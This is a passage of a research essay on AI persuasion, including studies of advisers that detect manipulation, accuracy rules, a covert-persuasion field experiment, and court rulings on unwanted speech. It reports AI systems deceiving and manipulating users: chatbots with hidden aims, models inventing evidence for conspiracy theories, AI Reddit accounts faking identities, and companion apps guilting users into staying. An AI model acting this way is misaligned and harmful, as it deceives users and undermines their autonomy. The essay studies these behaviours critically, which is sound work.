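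The adviser was also too cautious. When the AI was honest, people with an adviser chose the option it correctly recommended 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. In the hiring task, the adviser mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it treated honest advice about the best average return as possible manipulation, which reinforced the fears of people already nervous about losses. In a much larger set of simulations, with language models in place of the users, the drop was 14.8 percentage points.

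Whether the adviser does more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. It prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 manipulative conversations and causes about 9 in every 100 honest ones. If following bad advice and ignoring good advice do equal harm, the adviser is beneficial overall only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative. If following bad advice does ten times as much harm as ignoring good advice, the threshold falls to about one in forty. An adviser that suits someone dealing with unknown sellers could therefore be a nuisance to someone planning a holiday.

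An adviser would do better if it knew for certain what the other AI was trying to do. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half of them saw tags on the manipulative replies, beginning after the third reply, and could click to read the chatbot's tactic and aim. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards that aim, 78 per cent less than the 15.3 points for people who saw no tags.

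But the tags came from the chatbot's own plan, which the researchers had told it to write before each reply. An outside adviser would have only the conversation. When Smith and colleagues asked another AI to identify the tactics from the text, its answers matched human judges' barely more often than chance. Two human judges agreed only moderately with each other. The 78 per cent figure therefore supports making companies disclose what they have told their chatbots to do more than it shows what an adviser could achieve today.

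Both systems help people notice and resist manipulation, but they don't stop the manipulator from trying. A user of an adviser model also has to trust a second AI.

### Accuracy rules for the speaker

Labels, warnings and advisers require effort from the listener, while a rule that AI systems must argue accurately puts the burden on the AI. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested such a rule as part of four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

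GPT-4o, with its usual safeguards in place and permission to lie, raised belief in a theory by 11.9 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.9 points when arguing against it. People did not seem to notice which kind of conversation they were in. They said the AI that promoted the theory gave better arguments and more new information than the one that debunked it, and they rated the two as about equally unbiased.

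The researchers then instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it did not do so, often because it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, its arguments had 64 per cent of their earlier effect. It could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

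Developers can build this restraint into a model, but many had not done so. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed four leading models to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, and belief in it fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, and 41 to 89 per cent of their claims for the theories were false.

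Correcting the false claims afterwards also worked. In the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI had misled them, then talked to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended up lower than before the first conversation. To do this outside an experiment, someone would have to know which claims were false and who had heard them.

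Accuracy rules are the most promising of these protections for questions with factual answers. They would do less for the woman with the budget, because they would not help her notice unwanted persuasion or escape it. The same is true of a cap on speed and length, which let coached debaters tie with the AI in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### Leaving without losing the service

None of these experiments both let people refuse persuasion while keeping the service and recorded who did so. Orchinik and Rand required at least three exchanges with the model, and Smith and colleagues at least seven messages. The bookshop had no button to replace the chatbot's sales talk with a plain list. Smith and colleagues recommend that future studies let people leave freely and measure whether, when and why they do.

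A few results hint at how people might use a right to decline. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9 per cent of people who saw no warning dropped out before the end, compared with 10.3 per cent of those who saw the general warning and 11.6 per cent of those who also learned which side the model would take. These differences could be due to chance, and people abandon online surveys for many reasons. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their strongest message about party bias made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, by 0.20 standard deviations.

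Even people who know that a chatbot is manipulating them seldom tell it to stop. The participants who saw tags in Smith and colleagues' experiment sent 1,927 messages. About 40 per cent of these showed no resistance, and 6.6 per cent rejected a specific suggestion from the chatbot. Only eight messages told it to stop manipulating. Participants had to keep talking regardless, so some may have seen no point in objecting. But if people behave similarly outside the experiment, a right that takes effect only when someone tells the chatbot to stop would protect few of them.

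A better test would give people a useful assistant with a switch that turned off only persuasion, and would vary whether persuasion was on or off by default. Researchers would need to know who used the switch as well as how many people did. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in whichever direction it argued, and those people may also be the least likely to turn persuasion off.

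## Persuasion by AI in everyday use

Most participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a subject that the researchers chose. At home, people choose the subject themselves, so a chatbot meant to argue for a position may never get a chance to do so. Velez and colleagues designed their field experiment to measure how much chatbots persuade people under those conditions.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had a hidden aim

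They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and offered them a general-purpose assistant with web search, voice and file uploads. People could import a summary of their preferences from an AI they already used. After four weeks of getting used to the assistant, 3,160 of them were randomly assigned to one of three groups. For the next eight weeks, to the end of September 2026, everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

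| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Chat inside the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued against the person's view of basic income when an opening arose | About autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Ordinary | Argued openly against the person's view of basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |

The researchers chose basic income because hidden persuasion on the topic had a good chance of working. American politicians seldom discuss it, so few voters have firm views on it. It also fits into conversations about jobs, debts or automation. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations on the platform and everyday questions of money and work in 4.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for immigration and 0.04 per cent for abortion. An AI company might also want to promote basic income, since OpenAI's Sam Altman chairs a non-profit that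 studies guaranteed incomes as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

Even so, eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from one overt conversation. That is a little over 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. The result only just passed the researchers' preregistered test, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.069. On the question about $1,500 a month, opinion shifted by about one percentage point, an estimate compatible with no effect. A one-point shift could still decide a close referendum, though Velez and colleagues would expect less movement on a subject voters had already argued about for months.

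### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The researchers had expected basic income to come up at least once for nearly everyone in the stealth group, but after five weeks it had come up for only a third. They then added an economic news story to the daily digest and suggested money topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 40 per cent of the stealth group had still seen nothing about basic income. The subject appeared in 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

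Rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the stealth group raised a person's chance of meeting the argument meant for her by 51 percentage points. If the argument had moved each person it reached as far as the overt conversation moved people, the average effect would have been about half of 0.36, or 0.18 standard deviations. The actual average was 0.034, less than a fifth of that. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of only about 0.07 standard deviations for the people the argument did reach.

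People whose usual topics offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose topics offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. This is most likely because an aside is a poor way to argue. In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences about it came to about 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. If AI persuades mainly by making many claims, as the comparison with expert debaters suggests, a chatbot that must stay inconspicuous loses most of its advantage.

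The effect of each aside may also have worn off quickly. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the average. But these people fell into that group because of the topics they chose to discuss, so they may differ from the others in ways unrelated to timing.

### What users noticed, and what they could have refused

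Compared with the control group, people in the stealth group rated even this restrained chatbot as slightly more biased and slightly more inclined to persuade them, by 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, by less than 0.15 points. Their trust in it did not fall detectably, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. But the researchers were paying them to keep talking, so the number of messages is weak evidence of whether they would otherwise have left.

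The overt conversation was much easier to recognise as persuasion. People rated it 1.55 standard deviations more likely than the chat about autumn to be an attempt to persuade them, about twelve times the difference in the stealth group. So people can see and leave the form of persuasion that has the large effect. A right to decline would be easy to use against it, though in many cases the liberty to close the window would work nearly as well.

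Hidden persuasion is harder to refuse because a person must first suspect it. In this experiment, it also had little effect. A setting that bars unrequested political argument in advance could still cover it, but users would struggle to tell whether the company was honouring the setting. Velez and colleagues think outsiders are better placed to check. Hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so an auditor could send the same questions every week and look for answers that had become more political.

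Some aspects of the experiment probably made hidden persuasion look stronger than it would be in ordinary use. It covered a single subject on which opinions move easily, and the researchers added features to create openings for persuasion. Other aspects probably made it look weaker. The instruction was deliberately mild, and participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasion. The researchers also changed only the instruction, whereas a developer could train a model to be more persuasive or steer its web searches towards slanted sources. It is unknown whether even the small effect lasted, because the researchers cancelled a second survey once they saw how little opinion had moved.

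An earlier test on the same platform suggests that the effect depends heavily on the setting. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid everyone to discuss social media with the assistant. For some people, the assistant had a similar hidden instruction to present social media favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the later effect for basic income, and most of the shift remained three weeks later. The aim was still hidden, but the subject was certain to come up and remained the topic throughout the conversation.

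That also helps to explain the bookshop experiment, where a chatbot that hid its aim still got about twice as many people to choose a sponsored book as chance would predict. The shoppers had come to pick a book, so the chatbot could steer them in every conversation, and it only had to influence a choice they made within minutes. An aside about basic income had to change an opinion, and the change had to last until the next survey. Hidden steering is therefore probably a greater danger to someone asking which loan or pension to take than to someone whose assistant mentions welfare policy in passing.

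### Grok and r/changemyview

A company that worried less about being found out could make its chatbot push a view much harder. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, pushed claims about South Africa that hard in May 2025, whether by accident or by design. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

Users could not have declined these insertions beforehand, because they did not know they were coming. But the insertions had so little to do with the questions that users noticed them almost at once, and they drew ridicule. Velez and colleagues see this as a general difficulty for manipulators, because a company that wants a larger effect must raise its subject more often or argue for it more forcefully, and either makes the effort easier to detect. The difficulty is smaller where users have no alternative, or where the company's message fits what they asked.

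Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided detection in another way, by secretly running AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. The accounts also invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

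The members of r/changemyview had asked for persuasion, so a right to refuse argument would not have helped them. They had agreed to hear arguments from other people, who might be speaking from experience. They could not refuse arguments from an AI because the researchers did not tell them one was taking part. Any right to decline AI persuasion therefore also requires a duty to disclose that the speaker is an AI, even though knowing this does little to make people harder to persuade.

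The 98th percentile result is also hard to interpret. OpenAI had earlier asked contractors to rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the same forum, and their ratings put it at around the 78th percentile. Linch takes the gap as a sign that experiments which follow ethical rules underestimate how persuasive AI is. But a made-up account of being raped is powerful testimony whether a person or an AI writes it, and a human willing to lie as freely might also have done very well.

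### How often people raise politics

A chatbot has its best chance to argue about politics when the user raises the subject. Anthropic sampled 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in late September 2026. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 5.75 per cent of them touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting. In about 0.01 per cent, or some 25 conversations, users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for. Velez and colleagues found a similarly small share of election conversations on their own platform, where 0.74 per cent concerned the midterms.

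These figures are shares of conversations, so they understate how often politics comes up for a regular user. At the average rate, someone who talks to Claude ten times a week would touch on a political or social question two or three times a month. The shares also rise sharply as a vote approaches. On Election Day, about 10 per cent of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5 per cent were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

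Most of these people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's published data on how its models are used, also found that users seek information more than recommendations. It quotes a *New York Times* report from July about voters who photographed their ballots and asked a chatbot to help fill them in.

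The exceptions are few but important. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to weigh the options or help them decide in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A voter who has never heard of either judge is like the shopper with no favourite book. She has no view to defend, little other information, and a choice to make that day. She needs honest advice, and a right to refuse unrequested persuasion would not help her, because she asked for the advice.

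### The dispute over real-world effects

If AI out-argues champion debaters, its effects might be visible in elections by now, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds none. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that spending and lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats in key races by about four points. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing towards the Republicans.

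This is weak evidence about chatbots, because much of AI's persuasive advantage in experiments comes from conversation, which advertisements lack. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. But that report is from 2024, and operations that get caught may be clumsier than those that don't.

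Tadepalli reports that when one campaign had chatbots text voters, only 1.7 per cent replied. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 per cent stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more. If the campaign texted 100,000 voters, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would have a long exchange. Even if the chatbot won over all 340, support among the voters it texted would rise by only about a third of a percentage point.

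Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once one has it. In support, Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion would cost a campaign $48 to $75 per voter won over, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is much smaller than one might expect, given that the arguments cost almost nothing to write.

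Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. This seems to contradict the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, partly because Linch defines persuasion more broadly. Linch includes building relationships, holding an audience's attention and reshaping what a whole society takes for granted, none of which a debater has to do in a ten-turn chat.

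The sceptics seem right about persuaders who must first attract a listener. Most people who received the campaign's texts ignored them, and they needed no legal right to do so. But an assistant that someone opens every morning already has that person's attention. The best evidence on such assistants is the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, which was published after all three articles. It found that having a person's attention is not enough if the persuasion has to be covert. The untested case is an assistant that people rely on and that argues openly and at length on a subject they have raised.

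### Persuasive techniques in ordinary advice

Politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots, and a chatbot may influence their other decisions without being told to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in everyday advice. They took 40 popular questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of how things work, then simulated 6,000 conversations about them with five models. Another model played the user in 15 styles, from argumentative to tearful. The researchers told the models to be persuasive in some conversations and gave them only minimal instructions in the rest.

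Without any instruction to persuade, the models used at least one of 40 listed techniques in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. By far the most common was an appeal to logic, in 69 per cent of replies, followed by framing, or choosing which side of a matter to emphasise, in 34 per cent. In conversations about mental health, the models relied more on encouragement. Only 63 per cent of the most popular human answers to the same questions used any of the techniques. People appealed less to logic and more to fear or guilt and to their own experience, the kind of testimony that the Zurich accounts faked.

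Poungpeth and colleagues found persuasion in practically every AI reply they examined, so their definition of it is probably too broad. In one example, a student says that depression is making it hard to finish assignments. The reply mentions that more than 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode and suggests asking what help the school offers. The researchers class the statistic as social proof, the technique of pointing to what many other people do or feel, but most readers would call it kind and relevant. The study also involved no real users and did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

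The audit is still useful to anyone drafting a right to decline. If persuasion includes every reply that gives reasons, a chatbot could hardly answer a user who refused it. The student needs to be able to refuse a push towards a particular treatment and still hear why counselling might help. A workable refusal would have to cover something narrower than persuasion, such as argument for a public policy, product promotion, or pressure to continue a conversation.

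### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, often press users to keep talking. Their makers generally gain when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes to six popular apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.ai. In roughly two out of five, the companion tried to keep the user from leaving.

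When the user said goodbye, some AI companions made her feel guilty for leaving so soon or suggested that they would suffer without her. Others hinted at something she would miss, such as a photograph or a secret. Some ignored the goodbye and kept talking, and a few described physically holding her back.

De Freitas and colleagues then tried these tactics in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults. After people said goodbye, the most effective tactic led to as much as 14 times more activity than a neutral reply did. The baseline was low, since most people leave after a polite answer to their goodbye. Those who stayed did so out of curiosity or anger, with the angry ones staying to object, rather than because they enjoyed the chat. The same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, so a company that uses them to prolong chats by a few minutes may lose customers.

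Of the evidence here, this comes closest to the situation that a right to decline is meant for, in which a person has said no and the machine replies with reasons to change her mind. The angry users' experience also points to a flaw in any rule that relies on people to insist, because each time they repeated their refusal, they gave the companion another message to answer. A refusal would protect them better if it took effect the first time and the app could reply only with a goodbye.

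## Court cases on unwanted persuasion

Long before companion apps, courts ruled on disputes between people who wanted to persuade and people who did not want to listen. Most of the leading American cases concern the First Amendment, which stops the government, but not private companies, from abridging freedom of speech. Courts have therefore usually had to decide whether a city or legislature may protect unwilling listeners without violating speakers' rights. In Europe, and in disputes over contracts and wills, courts have also asked whether the persuader took advantage of someone who could not easily refuse.

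### At the front door

In *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Ohio city's law that made it a crime to knock or ring a doorbell to hand out leaflets. Most people in Struthers worked in the iron and steel industry, and many worked at night and slept during the day. The mayor's court had fined a Jehovah's Witness $10 for delivering an invitation to a religious meeting to a householder who was more irritated than pleased. The Court objected that the law put the community's judgement in place of each householder's, since the city could punish a caller even if the person who answered the door was glad to see her. It also held that freedom to distribute literature includes the right to receive it, so the ban restricted people who wanted the leaflets as well.

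The city could not refuse callers on behalf of every householder, but the Court left it free to punish anyone who called despite a householder's own refusal, such as a sign on the door.

The Court was more willing to let towns keep out salespeople. In Breard v. Alexandria (1951), which involved a magazine subscription salesman, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana city's ban on uninvited door-to-door selling. The ban worked like an opt-in, since sellers could visit only residents who had invited them. The Court has given advertising more protection since the 1970s, so the case is a weaker precedent now.

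In 1967 Congress gave householders a stronger power over their mail. Anyone who received an advertisement she considered sexually provocative could have the Post Office order the sender to stop writing to her and take her name off its mailing lists. Complaints about such mail had risen from 50,000 to 250,000 a year. Mail-order businesses argued that the law violated their right to communicate. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in Rowan v. Post Office Department (1970), and Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that nobody is entitled to force ideas, even "good" ones, on a person who does not want them. He accepted that householders would miss some information and arguments they ideally should consider.

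Nobody could review the householder's decision, so even if she called a fabric catalogue provocative, the sender had to stop mailing her. The order also covered anything the sender might mail her later, however innocent. If it had covered only similar material, she would have had to keep checking her mail, and an official would have had to decide what counted as similar, which the Court thought would look very much like censorship.

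The woman with the budget wants to refuse the chatbot's political arguments but keep its help with her debts, so somebody has to decide which sentences are political arguments. Rowan much more clearly supports a rule that lets her shut out a company altogether, like the Do Not Call Registry, which courts upheld partly by relying on Rowan. The mail in Rowan was also unsolicited, whereas she opened the chat herself.

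The U.S. Supreme Court gave the home still more protection in *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988). Groups of 11 to more than 40 opponents of abortion had gathered outside a doctor's house in Brookfield, Wisconsin, at least six times, for an hour or more each time. The town then banned picketing outside homes. The Court read the ban as covering only picketing aimed at a particular house, and upheld it on that reading. Protesters could still march through the neighbourhood, knock on doors, and write to or telephone residents. The doctor could not escape the picket without leaving home, and the Court presumed that people in that position did not want to hear it, so they did not have to put up a sign saying so.

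Justice William Brennan, dissenting, would have let the town limit the number of picketers, their hours and their noise. He argued that with those limits in place, a lone person walking quietly with a sign would no longer be intruding, so banning that person would suppress only the speech itself. His approach resembles a cap on a chatbot's speed and length more than a right to refuse the chatbot. It would make the persuasion less overwhelming, but the doctor would still have to put up with some of it.

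### The streetcar audience

Outside the home, American courts usually expect people to avoid unwanted speech by looking away or leaving. The captive-audience doctrine is the exception for people who cannot reasonably do either. Its best-known statement comes from a dissenting opinion.

In 1948 the company that ran the buses and streetcars in Washington, D.C., began playing radio programmes through loudspeakers. The programmes were about 90 per cent music, and the rest was announcements and advertisements. Two passengers objected. In *Pollak v. Public Utilities Commission of the District of Columbia* (1951), the D.C. Circuit noted that the station had promised advertisers "a guaranteed audience" and found that the announcements and advertisements deprived the passengers of liberty without due process.

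The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1952. It held that a passenger has less privacy on a public vehicle than at home, and that the liberty of others limits her own there. In a survey of passengers, only 3 per cent said they would oppose the radio even if a majority wanted it. Letting one objector switch it off would have overridden the rest. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who called himself a victim of the broadcasts, took no part because he felt too strongly about them.

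Justice William O. Douglas dissented. He wrote that people could turn off a radio at home or walk out of a restaurant, but someone who needed the streetcar to get to work could only "sit and listen, or perhaps to sit and to try not to listen". He thought circumstances could compel people as effectively as an order. He also feared that a service that played music might later broadcast politics. Justice Hugo Black accepted the music but thought that broadcasting news, speeches or propaganda would violate the First Amendment. The majority did not have to decide that, since nobody had seriously claimed that the programmes contained objectionable propaganda. According to Middle Tennessee State University, courts and scholars have since cited the case as much for the dissent as for the ruling.

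The majority's main reason does not apply to chatbots. Everyone on a streetcar hears the same loudspeaker, so turning off the music for one passenger takes it away from others who want to hear it. But a company can turn off political argument for one user without changing anyone else's conversation.

Twenty-two years later, Douglas cast the deciding vote in *Lehman v. City of Shaker Heights* (1974), a U.S. Supreme Court case about advertising on public transport. Harry Lehman, a candidate for the Ohio legislature, wanted to advertise inside the city's transit cars. The city sold space to banks, churches and cigarette makers, but had accepted no political advertisements in 26 years. Four justices upheld this policy because the city was running a business and could reasonably want to avoid controversy, any appearance of favouritism and the risk of imposing politics on captive passengers. Douglas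 also voted to uphold it, on the ground that Lehman had no right to force his message on people who could not decline it.

The four dissenters pointed out that a placard is easier to avoid than a loudspeaker, because a passenger can look elsewhere. They also objected that the city let a company advertise snowmobiles but would have turned away a group calling for laws against their noise. Commuters still saw cigarette advertisements but not political ones, so the ruling protected them from only some unwanted persuasion. Transit agencies have continued to rely on the case. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2021), SEPTA, the agency that runs Philadelphia's buses and trains, cited it to defend a ban on political advertisements.

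In other settings the Court has kept the doctrine narrow. In Cohen v. California (1971), it held that people who disliked a profane anti-draft slogan on a man's jacket in a courthouse could avert their eyes. In Snyder v. Phelps (2011), it declined to treat a dead soldier's father as a captive audience for picketers about 1,000 feet from the funeral. By these standards, most chatbot users are not captive, since they can quickly close the window. The employee who can ask about her pay only through a chatbot is closer to Douglas's commuter, particularly if she has to read the chatbot's opinions to find the answer.

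### A right not to listen

The captive-audience cases allow a government to protect listeners from private speakers. In *The First Amendment Right Against Compelled Listening* (2009), the legal scholar Caroline Mala Corbin argues that listeners should also have a constitutional right not to be made to listen to the government itself. American law already recognises a right to speak, a right to hear willing speakers and a right not to say what one does not believe. Corbin thinks the reasons for those rights also support this one. A person forced to hear the state's message loses some control over her own thinking, and a state that can command an audience has an advantage over other speakers in a public debate.

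In the encyclopedia entry *Captive Audience*, Shapiro likewise suggests that freedom from unwelcome messages may follow from the right not to profess a belief. Schoolchildren won that right in 1943, when the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not make them salute the flag. But the right arguably doesn't extend to listening, since children can silently disagree with a speech they have to hear, while reciting a pledge makes them appear to endorse it. Governments also make people listen to many things that few would want to abolish, such as school lessons and a judge's instructions to a jury.

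Corbin's right would cover a state chatbot that made people sit through the government's views before they could claim a benefit. It would not bind a private company, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. Protection against companies would have to come from a statute, which a company could then challenge under the First Amendment.

Such statutes may protect one person from a message but keep it from another who wants it. FIRE's *Martin v. City of Struthers* lists two later cases on this problem. In *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a village's requirement that people get a permit before going door to door for a cause. Residents could already put up signs to turn callers away, which the Court considered enough protection.

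In Hill v. Colorado (2000), the US Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a law that applied within 100 feet of the entrance to a health clinic. It barred people from coming within eight feet of another person, without her consent, to hand her a leaflet, protest or offer counselling. Under this opt-in rule, speakers could still stand where they were and talk, and interested patients could walk over. But in McCullen v. Coakley (2014), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept nearly everyone except patients and staff out of a 35-foot zone around abortion clinics. The challengers wanted to talk quietly with patients, and the zone prevented this even when a patient would have agreed.

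The clinic cases favour rules that let the listener give or withhold consent over rules that decide for her. An opt-in for political argument by chatbots would leave that choice to the listener. It would still be more open to challenge than Colorado's law, which applied to every subject, because it would single out political speech.

### Preachers, villagers and airmen

A Greek statute from the dictatorship of the late 1930s made proselytism a crime. Its definition included any attempt to intrude on someone's religious beliefs in order to undermine them, whether through inducements, through fraud, or by taking advantage of their "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety".

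Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, had been arrested more than sixty times for proselytism when he and his wife visited Georgia Kyriakaki in Crete in 1986. They talked for ten or fifteen minutes about the Swedish politician Olof Palme, pacifism and scripture. Kyriakaki's husband, the cantor at a local Orthodox church, told the police. The appeal court upheld Kokkinakis's conviction because he had "skilfully analysed" the Bible to a woman who knew too little doctrine to challenge him. One judge dissented, doubting that a cantor's wife was so naive. Kyriakaki said that the talk had not influenced her beliefs.

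In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights found by six votes to three that Kokkinakis's conviction for proselytism violated his freedom of religion. The Greek courts, as The Independent reported, had not established facts that amounted to improper proselytism. A state could punish improper methods, but it had to show what they were. Judge Louis-Edmond Pettiti went further, arguing that the Greek law was itself a violation (Pettiti (1993), in *Kokkinakis v. Greece*). A dissenting opinion, available from Lexploria, defended the conviction by contrasting open teaching with the use of false pretexts to get into someone's home.

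The dissent has a point about disclosure, because Kyriakaki testified that she would not have let the couple in if they had said they were Jehovah's Witnesses. Like a householder in Struthers, she could have refused them at the door, but she did not know she had a reason to. Members of r/changemyview were in the same position when they argued with accounts they did not know were AI.

Five years later, a second Greek case allowed a closer comparison, because the same people had tried to persuade both subordinates and people outside their authority. Three Pentecostal air force officers had tried to convert several airmen in their unit, and two of them had also preached to civilians. One airman, Georgios Antoniadis, said he felt obliged to take part in about seven religious discussions because the officers outranked him. Another, Athanassios Kokkalis, said one officer had raised religion with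 him about thirty times and another about fifty. He described them as very good officers who were always polite, but their approaches bothered him.

The civilians seem to have suffered more. Anastassia Zounara had sought out the officers' church to understand her husband, whose conversion had damaged their marriage. The officers visited her over about five months and told her that she and her children were possessed by the devil. She developed psychological problems and eventually cut off contact with them.

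The European Court of Human Rights, in *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), nevertheless allowed Greece to punish the officers for approaching the airmen but not for approaching the civilians. It reasoned that an airman may find it hard to withdraw from a conversation started by a superior, so talk that a civilian would be free to accept or reject may become harassment. The Court found no evidence that the civilians were under improper pressure. It also noted that the penalties were not particularly severe, as the officers would go to prison only if they offended again.

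The third airman, Nikolaos Kafkas, is the hardest case. He said he had approached one of the officers himself, to ask why the officer was so peaceful, and that nobody had pressed him to convert. His father said the officers had used their rank and "special skills of persuasion", and that his son had no will of his own. The Court sided with Greece on this count too, but by seven votes to two rather than eight to one. Five members of the European Commission of Human Rights, which had considered the case earlier, dissented over Kafkas. They pointed out that he, unlike the other airmen, had adopted the officers' beliefs (Schermers, Rozakis and colleagues, 1996, in *Larissis and Others v. Greece*).

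His conversion may show that he had listened willingly, or that the pressure had worked so well that he no longer recognised it. A right that depends on the listener's complaint would not protect someone who no longer recognises the pressure. But if courts disregard people who say they were glad to be convinced, they override the judgement that the right is supposed to protect.

### Compulsory meetings at work

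Employees are in some ways like the airmen, since their employer can discipline or dismiss them. For decades, American companies could require staff to spend paid hours in meetings where managers argued against joining a union. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections, had allowed such meetings since 1948.

In November 2024 the board reversed this rule in a case about Amazon, which had held many compulsory meetings before union votes at its warehouses on Staten Island, New York. The board decided, by three votes to one, that such meetings illegally interfere with employees' freedom to decide whether, when and how to take part in the debate about a union. It also reasoned that the meetings let managers watch how employees react, and that the threat of discipline for not attending makes the message more coercive.

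An employer could still argue against the union at a voluntary meeting if it told employees beforehand what the meeting was about, promised not to penalise anyone who stayed away or left, and kept no record of who attended. The last condition would matter for chatbots too, because an employer could learn something about each person's loyalties from a record of who had switched off its chatbot's arguments about the union.

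The dissenting member thought the decision violated employers' freedom of speech, and federal labour law does protect an employer's right to express views without threats or promises. The board defended the decision by saying that it restricted only the power to compel attendance, which leaves managers free to speak even if an employee stays at her desk.

The ruling's future soon became uncertain. In February 2025 the board's new acting general counsel, who decides which cases to bring, withdrew the guidance that had called for the ruling. For most of that year the board had too few members to decide cases. It regained a quorum in December with a Republican majority, which made a return to the older rule more likely.

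About a dozen states, including Oregon, New York and Minnesota, have their own laws, which would stand even if the federal decision were overturned. They typically forbid employers to punish anyone for refusing to attend a meeting or listen to a message about politics or religion. Union membership counts as a political matter. Of all the rules in this area, these come closest to a right to decline persuasion, since they protect the person who refuses and leave everyone else free to listen. They are also vulnerable to legal challenge. In September 2025 a federal judge blocked California's version while a challenge went ahead, finding that federal labour law probably overrode it and that it probably violated the First Amendment.

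### Undue influence and independent advice

Courts can also undo the results of persuasion. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a person can cancel a contract or gift if someone obtained it through pressure or a relationship of trust that left her without a free choice. Her relatives can challenge a will on the same grounds.

The standard for overturning a will because of persuasion is demanding. In Hall v. Hall (1868), an English judge said that a person making a will "may be led but not driven". Relatives may appeal to the person's affection, gratitude or pity. They go too far when they overpower the person's free choice without convincing their judgement, as when a nurse wears down a dying man until he signs for the sake of peace.

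English courts presume undue influence in gifts and contracts made during someone's lifetime when one person placed trust in another and the transaction calls for an explanation. The trusted person must then show that the other's decision was free. In Allcard v. Skinner (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given its superior almost everything she owned. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. The Court of Appeal thought that she could have recovered what remained of her gifts when she left the order, without proving that the superior was dishonest, but that she had waited too long to ask.

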